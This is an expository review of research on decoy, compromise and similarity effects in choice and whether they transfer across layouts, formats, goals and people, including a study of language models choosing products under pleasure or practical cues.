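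When an analyst can't justify a full diagram, weaker assumptions may still give a useful range. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) derives bounds on effects in a target by splitting each effect into parts and using a source experiment only for the parts whose mechanisms it shares with the target. This approach also works for the new goal that changes how novices respond. If half of the target's novices choose A without the decoy, the decoy could at most lead all novices or none of them to choose A, so its effect on the whole shop lies between −12.5 and 12.5 points. If the analyst assumes that the new goal can weaken the novices' response but can't strengthen or reverse it, the range narrows to 0 to 4 points. A shop that needs a 5-point gain for the decoy to be worthwhile could then reject it without running an experiment.

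## Whether context effects survive a change of task

Psychologists have repeated their experiments on context effects with tables turned on their side, pictures in place of numbers, time limits and new ways of asking for a preference. These experiments are the most direct human evidence on how a new task affects an interaction. Nearly all of them measure the effect separately in each task, so they can show whether its direction and size are similar, but not how well a model fitted in one task predicts choices in another.

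### Three effects in one task

Trueblood et al. (2013) report that a 2012 experiment by Trueblood produced the attraction, compromise and similarity effects in a single inference task, which asks people to reach a conclusion rather than say what they like. They then looked for all three effects in the rectangle task described earlier. They tested each effect on a separate group of students, who judged 720 sets of three rectangles. The two main rectangles had equal areas, but one was tall and the other wide.

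In the attraction experiment (49 students), the effect depended on which dimensions of the decoy were worse than those of the rectangle it resembled. The effect was clear when the decoy was worse on that rectangle's weaker dimension (p < 0.001), weaker when it was worse on both (p = 0.04), and not significant when it was worse only on the stronger dimension (p = 0.26). Huber and colleagues had found the same order with consumer goods in 1982. Finding the same order in both tasks is better evidence of a shared process than merely finding an effect in both. The similarity effect was also clear (p = 0.006, 62 students), but the compromise effect was borderline (p = 0.054, 59 students). Spektor and colleagues report that no study with rectangles had found a significant compromise effect by 2021.

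The attraction effect did not stay the same size when the task changed. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) report that even the most effective decoy shifted choices by only about four percentage points between sets whose decoys favored opposite options. When products were described by numbers, they found that adding a decoy to a pair shifted choices by 14 to 24 points.

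### Rows, columns and the middle position

A website can list three bikes with one bike per row or one per column. The numbers are the same either way, so a choice model without information about the layout must predict the same choices. But Spektor and colleagues review several experiments in which people's choices depended on the layout. With one option per row, people showed attraction and compromise effects, but the similarity effect reversed. With one option per column, the similarity effect appeared, the compromise effect reversed, and the attraction effect was weak or absent. One likely reason is that people find it easier to compare things in the same column, which contains all the prices in the first layout and everything about one bike in the second.

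Rearranging shapes can also change the attraction effect, which appeared when three rectangles were close together in a horizontal line and reversed when they formed a triangle.

Even the left-to-right order of the options matters. Trueblood and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 75 students who had seen the rectangles in all six orders. Among choices of either main rectangle, the one the decoy should have helped was chosen 37% to 63% of the time, depending on the order. The average over the six orders was 51%, so an analyst who ignored order would have seen almost no effect.

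Trueblood and colleagues describe these results as a mixture of standard, absent and reversed attraction effects. But much of the variation could be a main effect of position. To separate the two, one can compare how the helped rectangle and its rival did in the same place, with the decoy in the same place too:

| Place of the decoy | Place compared | Share of the helped rectangle there | Share of its rival there |
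|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | 63% | 63% |
| Right | Middle | 56% | 58% |
| Middle | Left | 59% | 50% |

When the decoy was at either end, people chose the middle rectangle about equally often whether or not the decoy resembled it. They favoured the rectangle similar to the decoy only when the decoy was between the other two. In the compromise sets, where the third rectangle was extreme rather than inferior, people also chose the middle rectangle in 53% to 59% of these choices. A model trained on one order could therefore fail on another because it had fitted a preference for the middle position as an interaction between the options.

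### Numbers and pictures

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depends on presenting attributes as numbers. Shoppers usually look at a television's picture, but most experiments had given its quality as a rating. In three studies, they randomly assigned people to see a decoy or not, and to see one attribute as a number or as an image. Comparing these four conditions is the direct test, described earlier, of whether an interaction changes.

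In the gamble studies, people chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and the decoy was a worse version of the unlikely one. The chance of winning appeared as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In the television study, picture quality appeared as a photo or as the average rating 80 other people had given the photo.

| Study | Attribute shown as | Share of the helped option without decoy | With decoy |
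|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | Photo | 53% | 35% |

For the televisions, the decoy's effect differed between the formats by 1.71 in log odds (p < 0.01). For the gambles, Frederick and colleagues tested each format separately, and a significant effect in only one format does not establish that the effects differ. If the four groups in each study were about equal in size, the difference is roughly 1.8 standard errors in the first study and 2.4 in the second. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the interaction shrank.

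The evidence for an actual reversal is weaker. The drop from 53% to 35% was not quite significant (p = 0.07). When Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 people online, the attraction effect with numbers recurred but the drop did not.

The images changed how people chose even without a decoy, so format altered the main effects as well. One reason may be that a photo with an average rating of 5.5 does not look like a 5.5 to everyone. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their television studies.

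They also ran many studies with realistic options, including drinks that people tasted, hotel rooms shown in photos, and films. Across these studies, the ones above, and their attempts to replicate other researchers' findings, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons where every attribute was a number, in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers, and in none of 27 where people had to perceive or experience at least one attribute.

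Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate a well-known result about magazine subscriptions. Among the 59 business students originally tested, adding a print-only subscription at the same price as print and web together raised the combined offer's share from 43% to 72%. Among 2,003 people online, the share went from 25% to 21%. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate the rectangle result with 179 people. But they compared sets of three with pairs, whereas Trueblood et al. had compared sets of three that had opposite decoys, and each person made 40 judgments instead of 720.

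The 27 null results are better evidence against large effects than against small interactions. Frederick and colleagues tested whether a decoy raised an option's share, and when it appeared to do so, they counted everyone who picked the decoy as a supporter of the rival option. This test can miss a weak effect that shifts the odds between the two options without raising the favored option's share. In one study, 1,088 people chose between a server with sharp images and a faster one with blurry images. Adding a decoy took the fast server from 40% to 41% and the sharp one from 60% to 51%. The odds of choosing the fast server over the sharp one rose by a factor of about 1.2, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

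Attraction effects don't strictly require numbers either, since Spektor and colleagues point to experiments that found robust effects without them. In some of those experiments, changing the layout reversed the effect, and they think the reversal might not happen with numbers.

### What a fair test requires

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had first reported the attraction effect, replied to Frederick and colleagues in 2014. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* (Liu and Trueblood) cites the reply for the idea that people with settled preferences are less inclined to compare options with each other. On that view, a fair test needs people who have not already made up their minds about the two main options. Many people know whether they prefer *Rocky* to *The Terminator*, or cherry drinks to grape ones, so a decoy is unlikely to sway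 them.

In a fair test, people must also see that the decoy is worse. The gamble studies seem to meet this condition, because few people picked the decoy in either format. The objection about settled preferences also applies less to these studies, since the same gambles produced an attraction effect when the chances were given as numbers.

These conditions mean that some of the null results don't count against the effect, but they also narrow the tasks to which it should transfer. If the effect requires undecided people and an obviously inferior option, a model that learned it from a survey about unfamiliar products should not apply it to regular customers buying their usual brand.

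Liu and Trueblood tested whether settled preferences weaken context effects. Online workers chose between jobs that involved counting shapes, such as three screens of 16 shapes or two screens of 24. In some blocks the workers had to do the job they chose, and in others they only chose. Nearly 160 people remained in each of two experiments after the least accurate fifth were excluded.

Doing the jobs changed what people liked. In the first experiment, workers who began by only choosing were evenly split between the two main jobs. Once they had to do the jobs they picked, only 34% of their choices went to the longer, easier one. The compromise effect was reversed from the start, and experience did not remove it:

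| | Longer job: share as the middle option | Share as an extreme | Shorter job: share as the middle option | Share as an extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doing any chosen jobs | 21% | 47% | 23% | 41% |
| While doing them | 16% | 32% | 21% | 56% |

Changing which job was in the middle shifted the log odds between the two jobs by about 1.4 before workers had experience with them and 1.7 while they were gaining it, in the opposite direction to a normal compromise effect. The main effect changed, but the interaction kept its sign and roughly its size. This is some of the best evidence that an interaction can survive a change in how well people know the options. It doesn't show that a normal compromise effect would also survive, because these workers never showed one.

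The second experiment put each job in its own row, the layout that had produced normal attraction and compromise effects in the table experiments. Both effects were still reversed, so the rule about rows and columns did not carry over to this task either.

Experience can also mean learning what the options are, as in some lottery experiments where people see no stated odds and must sample outcomes to learn how good each lottery is. According to Spektor and colleagues, the compromise effect reverses in such tasks and the attraction effect weakens, vanishes or reverses, but the similarity effect is the same as with stated odds.

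### Time to decide

Attraction and compromise effects generally appear only when people have enough time to choose. In the studies that Spektor and colleagues review, tighter deadlines made people less likely to choose the compromise, and more time strengthened both effects. People showed no attraction effect when they had 1.5 seconds to choose between lotteries whose prizes and odds appeared as colours and angles. But the similarity effect appeared even when people had only a quarter of a second.

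Across eight experiments in which people set their own pace, the attraction effect was reversed in the fastest decisions and normal in the slower ones, so the overall effect combined the two. Liu and Trueblood found the same pattern in their counting tasks. In the compromise sets, however, the reversal persisted even in the slowest decisions.

Deadline experiments and self-paced choices give different results for the similarity effect. The effect grew stronger when experimenters allowed more time, but when people set their own pace, it was in the usual direction in fast decisions and reversed in slow ones. Experimenters can assign deadlines at random, whereas people who set their own pace may take longer because a choice is hard or because they are careful. Deadline experiments are therefore the better guide to what would happen if a model fitted to an unhurried survey were used in an app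 where people tap in a second or two.

### Choosing and naming a price

Researchers can measure a person's preferences among the same options by asking which one they would choose or how much they would pay for each. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies in which context generally had less influence on willingness to pay than on choice. Many of the studies concern the timing of rewards or the framing of gains and losses. Experiments 3A to 3C tested the attraction effect, each with about 400 people.

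In each experiment, half the people saw options A and B, and the other half also saw a decoy that resembled B. Within each half, some people chose an option and others stated what they would pay for each one. The option with the higher price counted as preferred, and the analysis left out people who gave A and B the same price.

- In 3A, restaurant A had five stars and was 25 minutes away, B had four stars and was 15 minutes away, and the decoy had one star and was also 15 minutes away. People typed in their prices.
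- In 3B, apartment A had 475 square feet and was a 5-minute walk from work, while B had 650 and was 15 minutes away. The decoy was slightly larger than B, at 700 square feet, but 35 minutes away. Instead of choosing, people rated how likely they were to choose each apartment.
- In 3C, restaurant A had four stars and was 5 minutes away, B had five stars and was 25 minutes away, and the decoy had five stars and was 45 minutes away. People accepted or refused a series of prices from £10 to £100.

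| Experiment | Way of asking | Preferred B without decoy | Preferred B with decoy | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | Choice | 33% | 63% | 1.24 |
| | Price | 2% | 6% | 1.14 |
| 3B | Likelihood of choosing | 52% | 73% | 0.91 |
| | Price | 81% | 77% | −0.24 |
| 3C | Choice | 30% | 52% | 0.93 |
| | Price | 91% | 92% | 0.13 |

The decoy significantly affected choices in all three experiments but did not significantly affect prices in any of them. In percentage points, the difference between the two effects was also significant each time. But in 3A almost nobody would pay more for B, so the percentage had little room to fall and there were few people from whom to estimate a change. In log odds, the decoy's effect on prices in 3A was nearly as large as its effect on choices, though that estimate depends on roughly seven people who preferred B. Experiment 3C has a similar problem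 because the percentage was near the top of the scale, so 3B is the most convincing of the three.

Experiment 4B, with 1,442 people in the analysis, provides even stronger evidence. When the apartments differed in commuting time and in how recently the landlord had renovated them, a decoy raised B's share of choices from 19% to 43%, but prices favoured B 44% of the time without the decoy and 39% with it. These percentages are far enough from 0 and 100 that the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of units.

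The same experiment supports one possible explanation, which is that people who name a price may think of what similar things cost, and these outside comparisons dilute the decoy's influence. This should happen only if the attributes are related to market prices. The researchers kept the same numbers but relabelled the months since renovation as minutes to the supermarket, which is less closely related to rent. The decoy then raised B's share from 49% to 65% in choices and from 48% to 57% in prices. The two increases did not differ significantly, although the one in prices was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

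Asking people for prices instead of choices may matter little for attributes from which they infer nothing about the market. An analyst could therefore use the attributes to judge whether an interaction is likely to carry over from choices to prices.

### Decoys in the diamond market

Evidence from real sales counts against doubts about the practical value of the attraction effect. *Why Context Influences Preferences* cites work by Wu and Cosguner (2020) as evidence that decoys influence people who buy diamonds. These buyers have a strong incentive to choose carefully, so the effect is not confined to people with nothing at stake.

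The diamond finding is compatible with what Frederick and colleagues found about numbers and pictures, because online shops list diamonds by price, weight and standard grades, much like the tables in the laboratory experiments. It is evidence that the effect can carry over from a survey to a purchase when the format is similar, but it is weak evidence about shops where people judge quality by eye. Sales records also lack random assignment, which raises the same problem as in the pet shop example.

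### Whether the attention mechanism could transfer

Trueblood and colleagues' attention model could explain some of these reversals. In that model, the attraction effect reverses when people spend longer comparing dissimilar options than similar ones. They predict that the compromise effect will then reverse too, but that the similarity effect will remain.

The experiments tested this by having people choose between businesses based on two advisers' ratings. Before each choice, some had to identify the two businesses with the most similar ratings, and others the two with the least similar ratings. About 100 people took part in the attraction experiment, 120 in the similarity experiment and 100 in the compromise experiment. The percentages are the helped option's share of the choices that went to either it or its rival, so 50% means no effect.

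| Effect | After finding similar pairs | After finding dissimilar pairs | Prediction for dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 55% | 47% | Reversal |
| Similarity | 53% | 54% | Normal effect |
| Compromise | 62% | 56% | Reversal |

The attraction effect changed in the predicted direction by about 2.4 standard errors, but 47% is too close to 50% to establish a reversal. The compromise effect did not reverse. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that position interfered, because the effect persisted mainly when the compromise option was in the middle row. They looked at position only after seeing the results, so this explanation needs a new test.

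They also fitted the model to the 75 students' choices and response times in the rectangle task. Only the version in which both similarity and position affected attention correctly predicted that people would choose the helped rectangle more often than its rival. But they fitted and assessed the model on the same task. In their simulations of the business choices, they had to make attention more sensitive to similarity for the compromise effect than for the other two effects. If that setting has to change between effects, it may also have to change between tasks.

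Even so, the comparison process could transfer where the effect does not. In the earlier example, A and B each gain 1 point on average when someone compares them with decoy D. Suppose that in the source, 60% of the comparisons with D involve A and 40% involve B, so A gains 0.2 points more than B per comparison. If a new layout changes the split to 30% and 70%, B gains 0.4 points more than A, and the effect reverses. An analyst who carried over the rule for gains and used eye tracking to measure the new split could predict this reversal without observing any choices in the target.

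The prediction assumes that the layout changes only where people look. The model takes the attribute values as given, so it can't explain what happens when a photo gives people a different or vaguer idea of quality than a number does. Spektor and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how precisely people picture the options, may be more useful there, but Trueblood and colleagues note that nobody has yet built it into a formal model.

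Prices raise a different problem, because people seem to compare the options with goods outside the choice set. The attention framework allows for comparisons with remembered goods, but the versions Trueblood and colleagues tested do not include them. To extend such a model from choices to prices, an analyst would also have to find out which goods people had in mind.

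## Whether interactions survive a change of goal

Asking a person to pick the worst of three laptops instead of the best changes the goal but not the laptops or the person's tastes. This is the cleanest change of goal, and data on it are plentiful because many surveys collect both choices.

Analysts usually assume that one utility function explains both best and worst choices. In a logit model, the probability of picking an option with utility V as the best is proportional to exp(V), and the probability of picking it as the worst is proportional to exp(−V). The commuter in the first section, with utilities of −0.5 for driving, −1.5 for sharing a car and −3 for public transport, would pick them as the worst 6%, 17% and 77% of the time.

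If the assumption also covers interactions, a decoy that makes A more appealing should make people less likely to name A the worst. With utilities of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −2 for decoy D, people would name D the worst 82% of the time, B 11% and A 7%. The odds of B to A would be about 1.6 to 1, compared with even odds when D is absent. But suppose an option gains only when it fits the person's goal better than a similar option does. When the goal is to find the worst option, D fits better than A, so D should gain and the odds between A and B need not change. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities, but it would need about 2,800 people to collect 500 choices of A or B as the worst, since most people would name D.

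### One utility function for best and worst

Few researchers check even the simpler part of the assumption, that the weights on attributes are the same. *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?*, a systematic review of 119 studies in agricultural and environmental economics, found that 114 did not test it.

Health economists tested the effect of changing the goal in an online survey about programmes that help people manage chronic pain. Each person saw 12 sets of three programmes, which differed in cost and in how far they were tailored to the individual. In each set, 156 people picked only the best programme and 155 others picked only the worst. Judging by the best choices, people would pay about £16 for more personal information, but judging by the worst choices, they would pay only about £9. The researchers calculated these amounts from choices, whereas people in the pricing experiments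 of the previous section named a price themselves. Willingness to pay differed significantly between best and worst choices for two of the four tailored features. Because willingness to pay is a ratio of two coefficients, the scale parameter cancels, so extra noise can't explain the difference and the goal must have changed the weights.

The researchers also estimated that the scale was about 20% larger for best choices, which would make worst choices noisier. This estimate is less certain because their model used the same weights for both kinds of choice.

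A third group of 517 people picked both the best and the worst. Their best choices were less consistent than those of people who picked only the best. A model that sorted people by the attributes they seemed to use put 36% of the best-only group in the class that used every attribute, but only 1% of the group that picked both. Most of the rest of that group seemed to ignore cost. Such a model can't distinguish people who ignore cost from people who care little about it. The researchers had also recruited the third group four months earlier instead of assigning people to it at random. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the obvious fix of collecting both answers and analysing only the best choices.

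Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Greenacre, Dunn and Mocanu (2015), in *Heterogeneity in the consistency of best-worst scale responses*, describe earlier research as finding a persistent inconsistency too large to ignore. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014) compared the same three kinds of task and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times Are Interchangeable*.

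Differences between people can look like inconsistency. In *What are colorectal cancer survivors' preferences for dietary advice?*, willingness to pay also differed between best and worst choices, possibly because some people liked advice by telephone while others disliked it. Suppose a telephone service has a utility of 2 for half the respondents and −2 for the other half, and two alternatives have a utility of 0 for everyone. Respondents will then choose the telephone service as best in 43% of answers and as worst in 43%. An analyst who fits one set of weights to everybody will conclude from the best choices that people like the telephone and from the worst choices that they dislike it, even though each person has consistent preferences. *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* offers a way to distinguish such differences from real inconsistency, which may have affected only some of the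 respondents in its case study.

### A different rule for the worst

These results cover only main effects and weights, because every set in the chronic pain survey had three options and nobody measured the effect of adding one. Geržinič, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) came closer to studying interactions in *Estimating decision rule differences between 'best' and 'worst' choices*, where they fitted a model in which people can use different rules to choose the best and worst options. People were more likely to choose the best option by adding up its strengths and weaknesses, and the worst by trying to minimise regret.

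An option's regret depends on the other options available. Suppose laptops A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for speed and 1, 2 and 3 for battery life. Each totals 4, so a person who adds up the scores is indifferent. In a simple regret model, an option's regret is the sum of its shortfalls against every other option on every attribute. With only A and B, each has a regret of 1. Adding C raises A's regret to 3 but B's only to 2, because A trails C by 2 on battery life and B trails it by 1. If the probability of naming an option the worst is proportional to the exponential of its regret, the odds of naming A rather than B go from even to about 2.7 to 1. A person who adds up scores would not show this compromise effect.

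If Geržinič and colleagues are right, options can interact when people look for the worst one even if they don't interact when people look for the best. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing how well different rules fit the choices. Two rules can fit the same choice sets almost equally well and still predict different effects from adding a new option.

### Value depends on the goal

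Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the related question of whether people's choices depend on the reward an option offers or on its fit with their current goal. In most experiments people pick what they like best, so the two coincide. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated them by having people choose the best of four consumer goods in some blocks and the worst in others. In two studies with 30 participants each, people first rated every item on its own.

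Earlier work had shown that people choose faster when all the options are good. But a higher average value slowed people down when they had to choose the worst option, by about as much as it sped them up when they had to choose the best. If reward itself sped people up, both kinds of choice should have been faster. Once the analysis included how well the options fitted the goal, their reward value had no significant effect on speed. The result held in a further study in which people could receive one of the products.

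Frömer and colleagues reproduced the reversal with an existing model in which evidence for each option builds up over time while the options compete. They only had to give the model each item's fit with the goal instead of its reward. The process carried over to the new goal once they had changed its inputs.

In this study, the gap in value between the most suitable item and the rest predicted how reliably people picked that item, and the strength of this relation did not differ significantly between the two goals. This is consistent with the assumption about best and worst choices, since the same result would be expected if people simply reversed the sign of their utilities. However, with 30 people per study, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

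The change here was in main effects. The average value of a set depends on all its options, but it affected how long people took and had no significant effect on how consistently they chose.

Most new goals do more than reverse a ranking. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 people to imagine that they had crash-landed on a desert island, and to rate how useful each of 120 items from the cargo would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.12, and squaring it gives a shared variance of 1.4%.

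The figure slightly understates the overlap, because correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.54 across people and their squares average about 6%. It is also weak evidence about goals in general, because the study needed two goals with weakly related ratings to tell their effects apart in the brain.

The next day, people chose between two items at a time for one goal or the other. Their ratings for the current goal predicted these choices well, but their ratings for the other goal and their estimates of what the items cost did not. Main effects learned under one goal would therefore have been almost useless for predicting choices under the other. Castegnetti and colleagues also found a pattern of brain activity that represented usefulness in the same way for both goals, so part of the valuation process may be shared. Because each choice involved only two items, the study can't show preference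 interactions.

### Goals that change the attraction and compromise effects

Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010), in *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, did vary the choice set. Their experiments used the distinction between a promotion focus, in which people aim for gains and achievements, and a prevention focus, in which they aim to avoid losses and meet obligations. They induced a promotion focus by asking people to write down two of their hopes and ideals, and a prevention focus by asking for two of their duties and obligations. They then described products by promotion attributes, such as a laptop's speed and memory, or by prevention attributes, such as its weight and warranty.

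For each set of products, the researchers compared people whose focus matched the attributes with people whose focus didn't. Both groups saw the same products, so any difference in a context effect came from the goal. The researchers measured the compromise effect as the change in an option's share, relative to a neighbouring option, when that option moved from the edge of the set to the middle. The table gives averages of their reported effects, in percentage points.

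| Effect and products | Focus matches attributes | Focus doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, all eight categories (200 people) | 21 | −2 |
| – phone plans, credit cards, frequent flier programmes | 23 | −24 |
| – the other five categories | 19 | 11 |
| Compromise, the first three categories again (489 people) | 18 | −33 |
| Attraction, seven categories (187 people) | 17 | 6 |

The compromise effect was larger with a matching focus in 21 of 32 comparisons, and the attraction effect in 13 of 14. A single comparison is weak evidence, because each cell of the first experiment had about 17 people, which gives the difference between two compromise effects a standard error of roughly 30 points. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the test treated the comparisons as independent, even though many came from the same people.

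These results are the strongest evidence that a goal can change interactions between options. The reversal of the compromise effect is especially informative because noisier choices alone can't reverse an effect. In the first experiment, the average effect with a mismatched focus was negative for phone plans, credit cards and camcorders. When Levav and colleagues tested phone plans, credit cards and frequent flier programmes on a new sample, it was negative for all three. For hotels and fitness clubs, the average effect in the first experiment was larger under a mismatched focus, contrary to the prediction, but participants' ratings suggested that the researchers had misclassified some of the attributes in those categories. The weaker attraction effect is harder to interpret because people with a mismatched focus may have cared less about both attributes and chosen more erratically.

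Levav and colleagues' explanation is that when both attributes serve a person's goal, the person feels conflict about giving up either one and looks for a reason to choose, which a decoy or a middle position provides. They build on *Choice Based on Reasons*, in which Simonson had people think aloud and found that those swayed by the choice set took longer and were more likely to weigh pros and cons. In a further experiment with only two options, 97 students rated the choice as more difficult with a matching focus, and this held in all 16 comparisons.

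They explain the reversal by how losses add up. If neither attribute serves the goal, the middle option means a moderate loss on both, while an extreme option means a large loss on one and none on the other. Each additional unit of loss usually hurts less than the one before. For example, if pain equals the square root of the loss, two losses of 50 hurt more than one loss of 100 (14.1 against 10), so people choose an extreme option.

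Mourali, Böckenholt and Laroche (2007), in *Compromise and Attraction Effects under Prevention and Promotion Motivations*, found that prevention-focused consumers showed a stronger compromise effect and a weaker attraction effect than promotion-focused ones. Both differences grew when people had to justify their choices. Levav and colleagues found that a prevention focus usually strengthened the attraction effect for products with prevention attributes, but their results agree in direction with those of Mourali and colleagues when averaged over both kinds of attribute, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The compromise effect averaged 12 points under prevention and 6 under promotion, and the attraction effect averaged 9 points under prevention and 14 under promotion.

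An analyst who wanted to apply an interaction to a new goal would therefore need to know both the goal and how it relates to the attributes shown. Neither study fitted a model under one focus and used it to predict choices under the other.

Moods and social situations may also change preference interactions. In the eight experiments of *Attraction and compromise effects under social exclusion* (2023), the attraction effect was stronger when consumers felt rejected, and the compromise effect was stronger when they felt ignored. These feelings aren't goals, but the interactions changed with them while the products stayed the same.

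### Language models shopping for pleasure or for use

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models about 140,000 product choices and varied the shopper's purpose to test a theory by Bordalo and colleagues. The theory is that people first decide what kind of problem they face and then weigh the attributes accordingly. For example, someone who thinks of jam as a treat rather than a staple pays more attention to quality and less to price.

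Each question offered a standard and a premium version of one of 100 products. A sentence before each question suggested either pleasure or practicality. The sentences came in five pairs. In one pair, the shopper was either treating themselves after a demanding project or making an ordinary purchase. In another, they were paying either with a gift card or from a bank account. None mentioned the price or quality of either version.

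Every model chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it as after the practical cues. To find out whether the cues had also changed the weights, Sun and colleagues raised the premium product's price in steps, up to double, and separately varied the quality of its description. They then fitted this regression for each model, once for price and once for quality:

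ℓ = β_H × Hed + β_R × log r + β_HR × Hed × log r + controls

Here ℓ is the log odds of choosing the premium option, and Hed is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one. In the price version, r is the factor by which the premium price has risen, and in the quality version, it is the ratio of the two quality scores. β_R is the sensitivity to price or quality after a practical cue, β_H is the boost that a pleasure cue gives the premium option, and β_HR is the change in sensitivity when the cue is pleasure instead of practical.

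Suppose the log odds of choosing the premium version are −0.5 after a practical cue, β_R for price is −1 and β_H is 1. Doubling the price then lowers the premium version's share from 38% to 23%. If β_HR is 0, the same doubling after a pleasure cue lowers it from 62% to 45%, because the cue raises the log odds by 1 at both prices. If β_HR is 0.5, the share falls only from 62% to 54%, because the pleasure cue halves the effect of price on the log odds.

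The theory predicts a positive β_HR for both price and quality, meaning that pleasure cues make a shopper less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this for ten of the models, since log odds were not available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 50 combinations of model and cue, 26% matched the prediction for both attributes, 62% matched it for only one, and 12% changed in the opposite way on both. If the direction of each change were a coin toss, 25% would match on both. The estimates were precise, so the models did respond to the cues, but not consistently in the predicted directions.

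Requiring both changes is stricter than the theory, which concerns the weight on quality relative to price. In the 62%, both sensitivities grew or both shrank, as they would if the cue had mainly changed the scale. If a pleasure cue halved a model's sensitivity to price and cut its sensitivity to quality by a tenth, quality would count for 80% more relative to price, but this combination would not be among the 26%. The share in which the relative weight moved as predicted could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The comparison with people is also indirect, because no human participants answered the same questions.

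β_HR measures an interaction between a cue and an attribute, so it shows whether a goal changes weights. Its name could suggest a preference interaction, but choices between only two options can't reveal one. Pleasure cues consistently favour the premium version, which is a change in the main effects, while the evidence about weights is mixed. These choices don't show whether a decoy would have the same effect on the models after both kinds of cue or opposite effects.

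Earlier context can also influence a model's choice when the shopper states no purpose. Sun and colleagues gave models eight example questions about other products, each with a cue but no answer, followed by a question with no cue. When all eight cues were practical, seven of the models chose the premium version 49% of the time on average, compared with 74% when all eight were about pleasure. An assistant that has just helped someone shop for several treats might therefore be more likely to choose the expensive dish soap too.

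In four Qwen models, reasoning before answering left the cues' effect on choices as large as before or made it larger. It also made the weights consistent with the theory in all four models, but only for the cue that came closest to stating the goal, which told the model to focus on what the product would be like to use or on how to complete the purchase.

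## Whether interactions hold from one user to another

Researchers usually report context effects as averages over all participants, and a model trained on pooled choices learns those averages. These averages can predict a new user's choices poorly, because people differ in which effects they show and because averaging can create an interaction that no individual has.

### Few people show all three effects

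Liew, Howe and Little (2016), in *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects*, repeated two experiments, including Trueblood's 2012 inference task, on the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Individuals generally did not show all three effects. Some tended to show either the similarity effect or the compromise effect, but not both. Many people strongly favoured one attribute, and these biases were much larger than any context effect.

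In the inference task, people see how strong two eyewitnesses' testimony is against each of three suspects and decide who is guilty. *Betrayed by averaging*, Richard Morey's article for the Psychonomic Society, reports that people on average chose the three suspects about equally often, so there seemed to be no compromise effect. But when Liew and colleagues grouped people who chose alike, they found six clusters. People in one cluster showed a strong compromise effect, while people in each of the other five favoured one of the two extreme suspects. No cluster resembled the average, so a model that had learned the three-way tie would have been wrong about all six.

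*A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) reanalysed five studies with 738 participants in total. People with a stronger attraction effect also tended to have a stronger compromise effect and a weaker or reversed similarity effect. The table gives the correlations across people.

| Task | Attraction and compromise | Attraction and similarity | Compromise and similarity |
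|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 0.44 | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| Consumer products, repeated by Liew and colleagues | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| Preferences, attributes grouped by option | 0.23 | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| Murder suspects | 0.39 | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| Largest rectangle | 0.47 | −0.30 | −0.16 |

All the signs agree, and only the last two figures in the right-hand column are compatible with zero. Changes of layout produced the same opposition in the table experiments described earlier. Perhaps people differ in which comparisons they habitually make, much as layouts differ in which comparisons they encourage. A new user's response to a decoy would then help predict their response to a middle option, but only roughly, because a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Each correlation was measured within a single task, so these results are not evidence that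 a person keeps the same pattern in another task.

Adding up one person's choices across two mirror-image sets can suggest an effect that isn't there. Suppose that in one set, someone picks the option that the effect should help 30 times and its rival 20 times, so the helped option gets 60%. In the mirror-image set, the counts are 10 and 15, so the helped option gets 40%. The average is 50%, which means no effect. Many researchers have instead added up the counts, which gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, and wrongly suggests a small effect. Katsimpokis and colleagues found that the two methods led to different conclusions in 4 of 15 cases, all of them compromise or similarity effects. In those sets, people who favour one attribute often choose the third option, which leaves unequal totals for the other two.

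Cavagnaro, Pettit and colleagues (2023) report in *Identifying context effect sweet spots* that studies still tend to analyse aggregate shares. They propose a test that turns a hypothesis about one person's preferences into limits on that person's choice probabilities, then measures how well the person's choices support the hypothesis.

### An interaction that nobody has

Suppose a café sells lattes and tea, and then adds cappuccinos. The exponentiated utilities of latte, tea and cappuccino are 9, 1 and 9 for coffee drinkers, and 1, 9 and 1 for tea drinkers. Each group obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whether or not the café sells cappuccinos, coffee drinkers choose latte over tea by 9 to 1, and tea drinkers choose tea over latte by 9 to 1.

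| Customers | Latte / tea | Latte / tea / cappuccino | Change in log odds of latte over tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half coffee drinkers, half tea drinkers | 50% / 50% | 28% / 44% / 28% | −0.43 |
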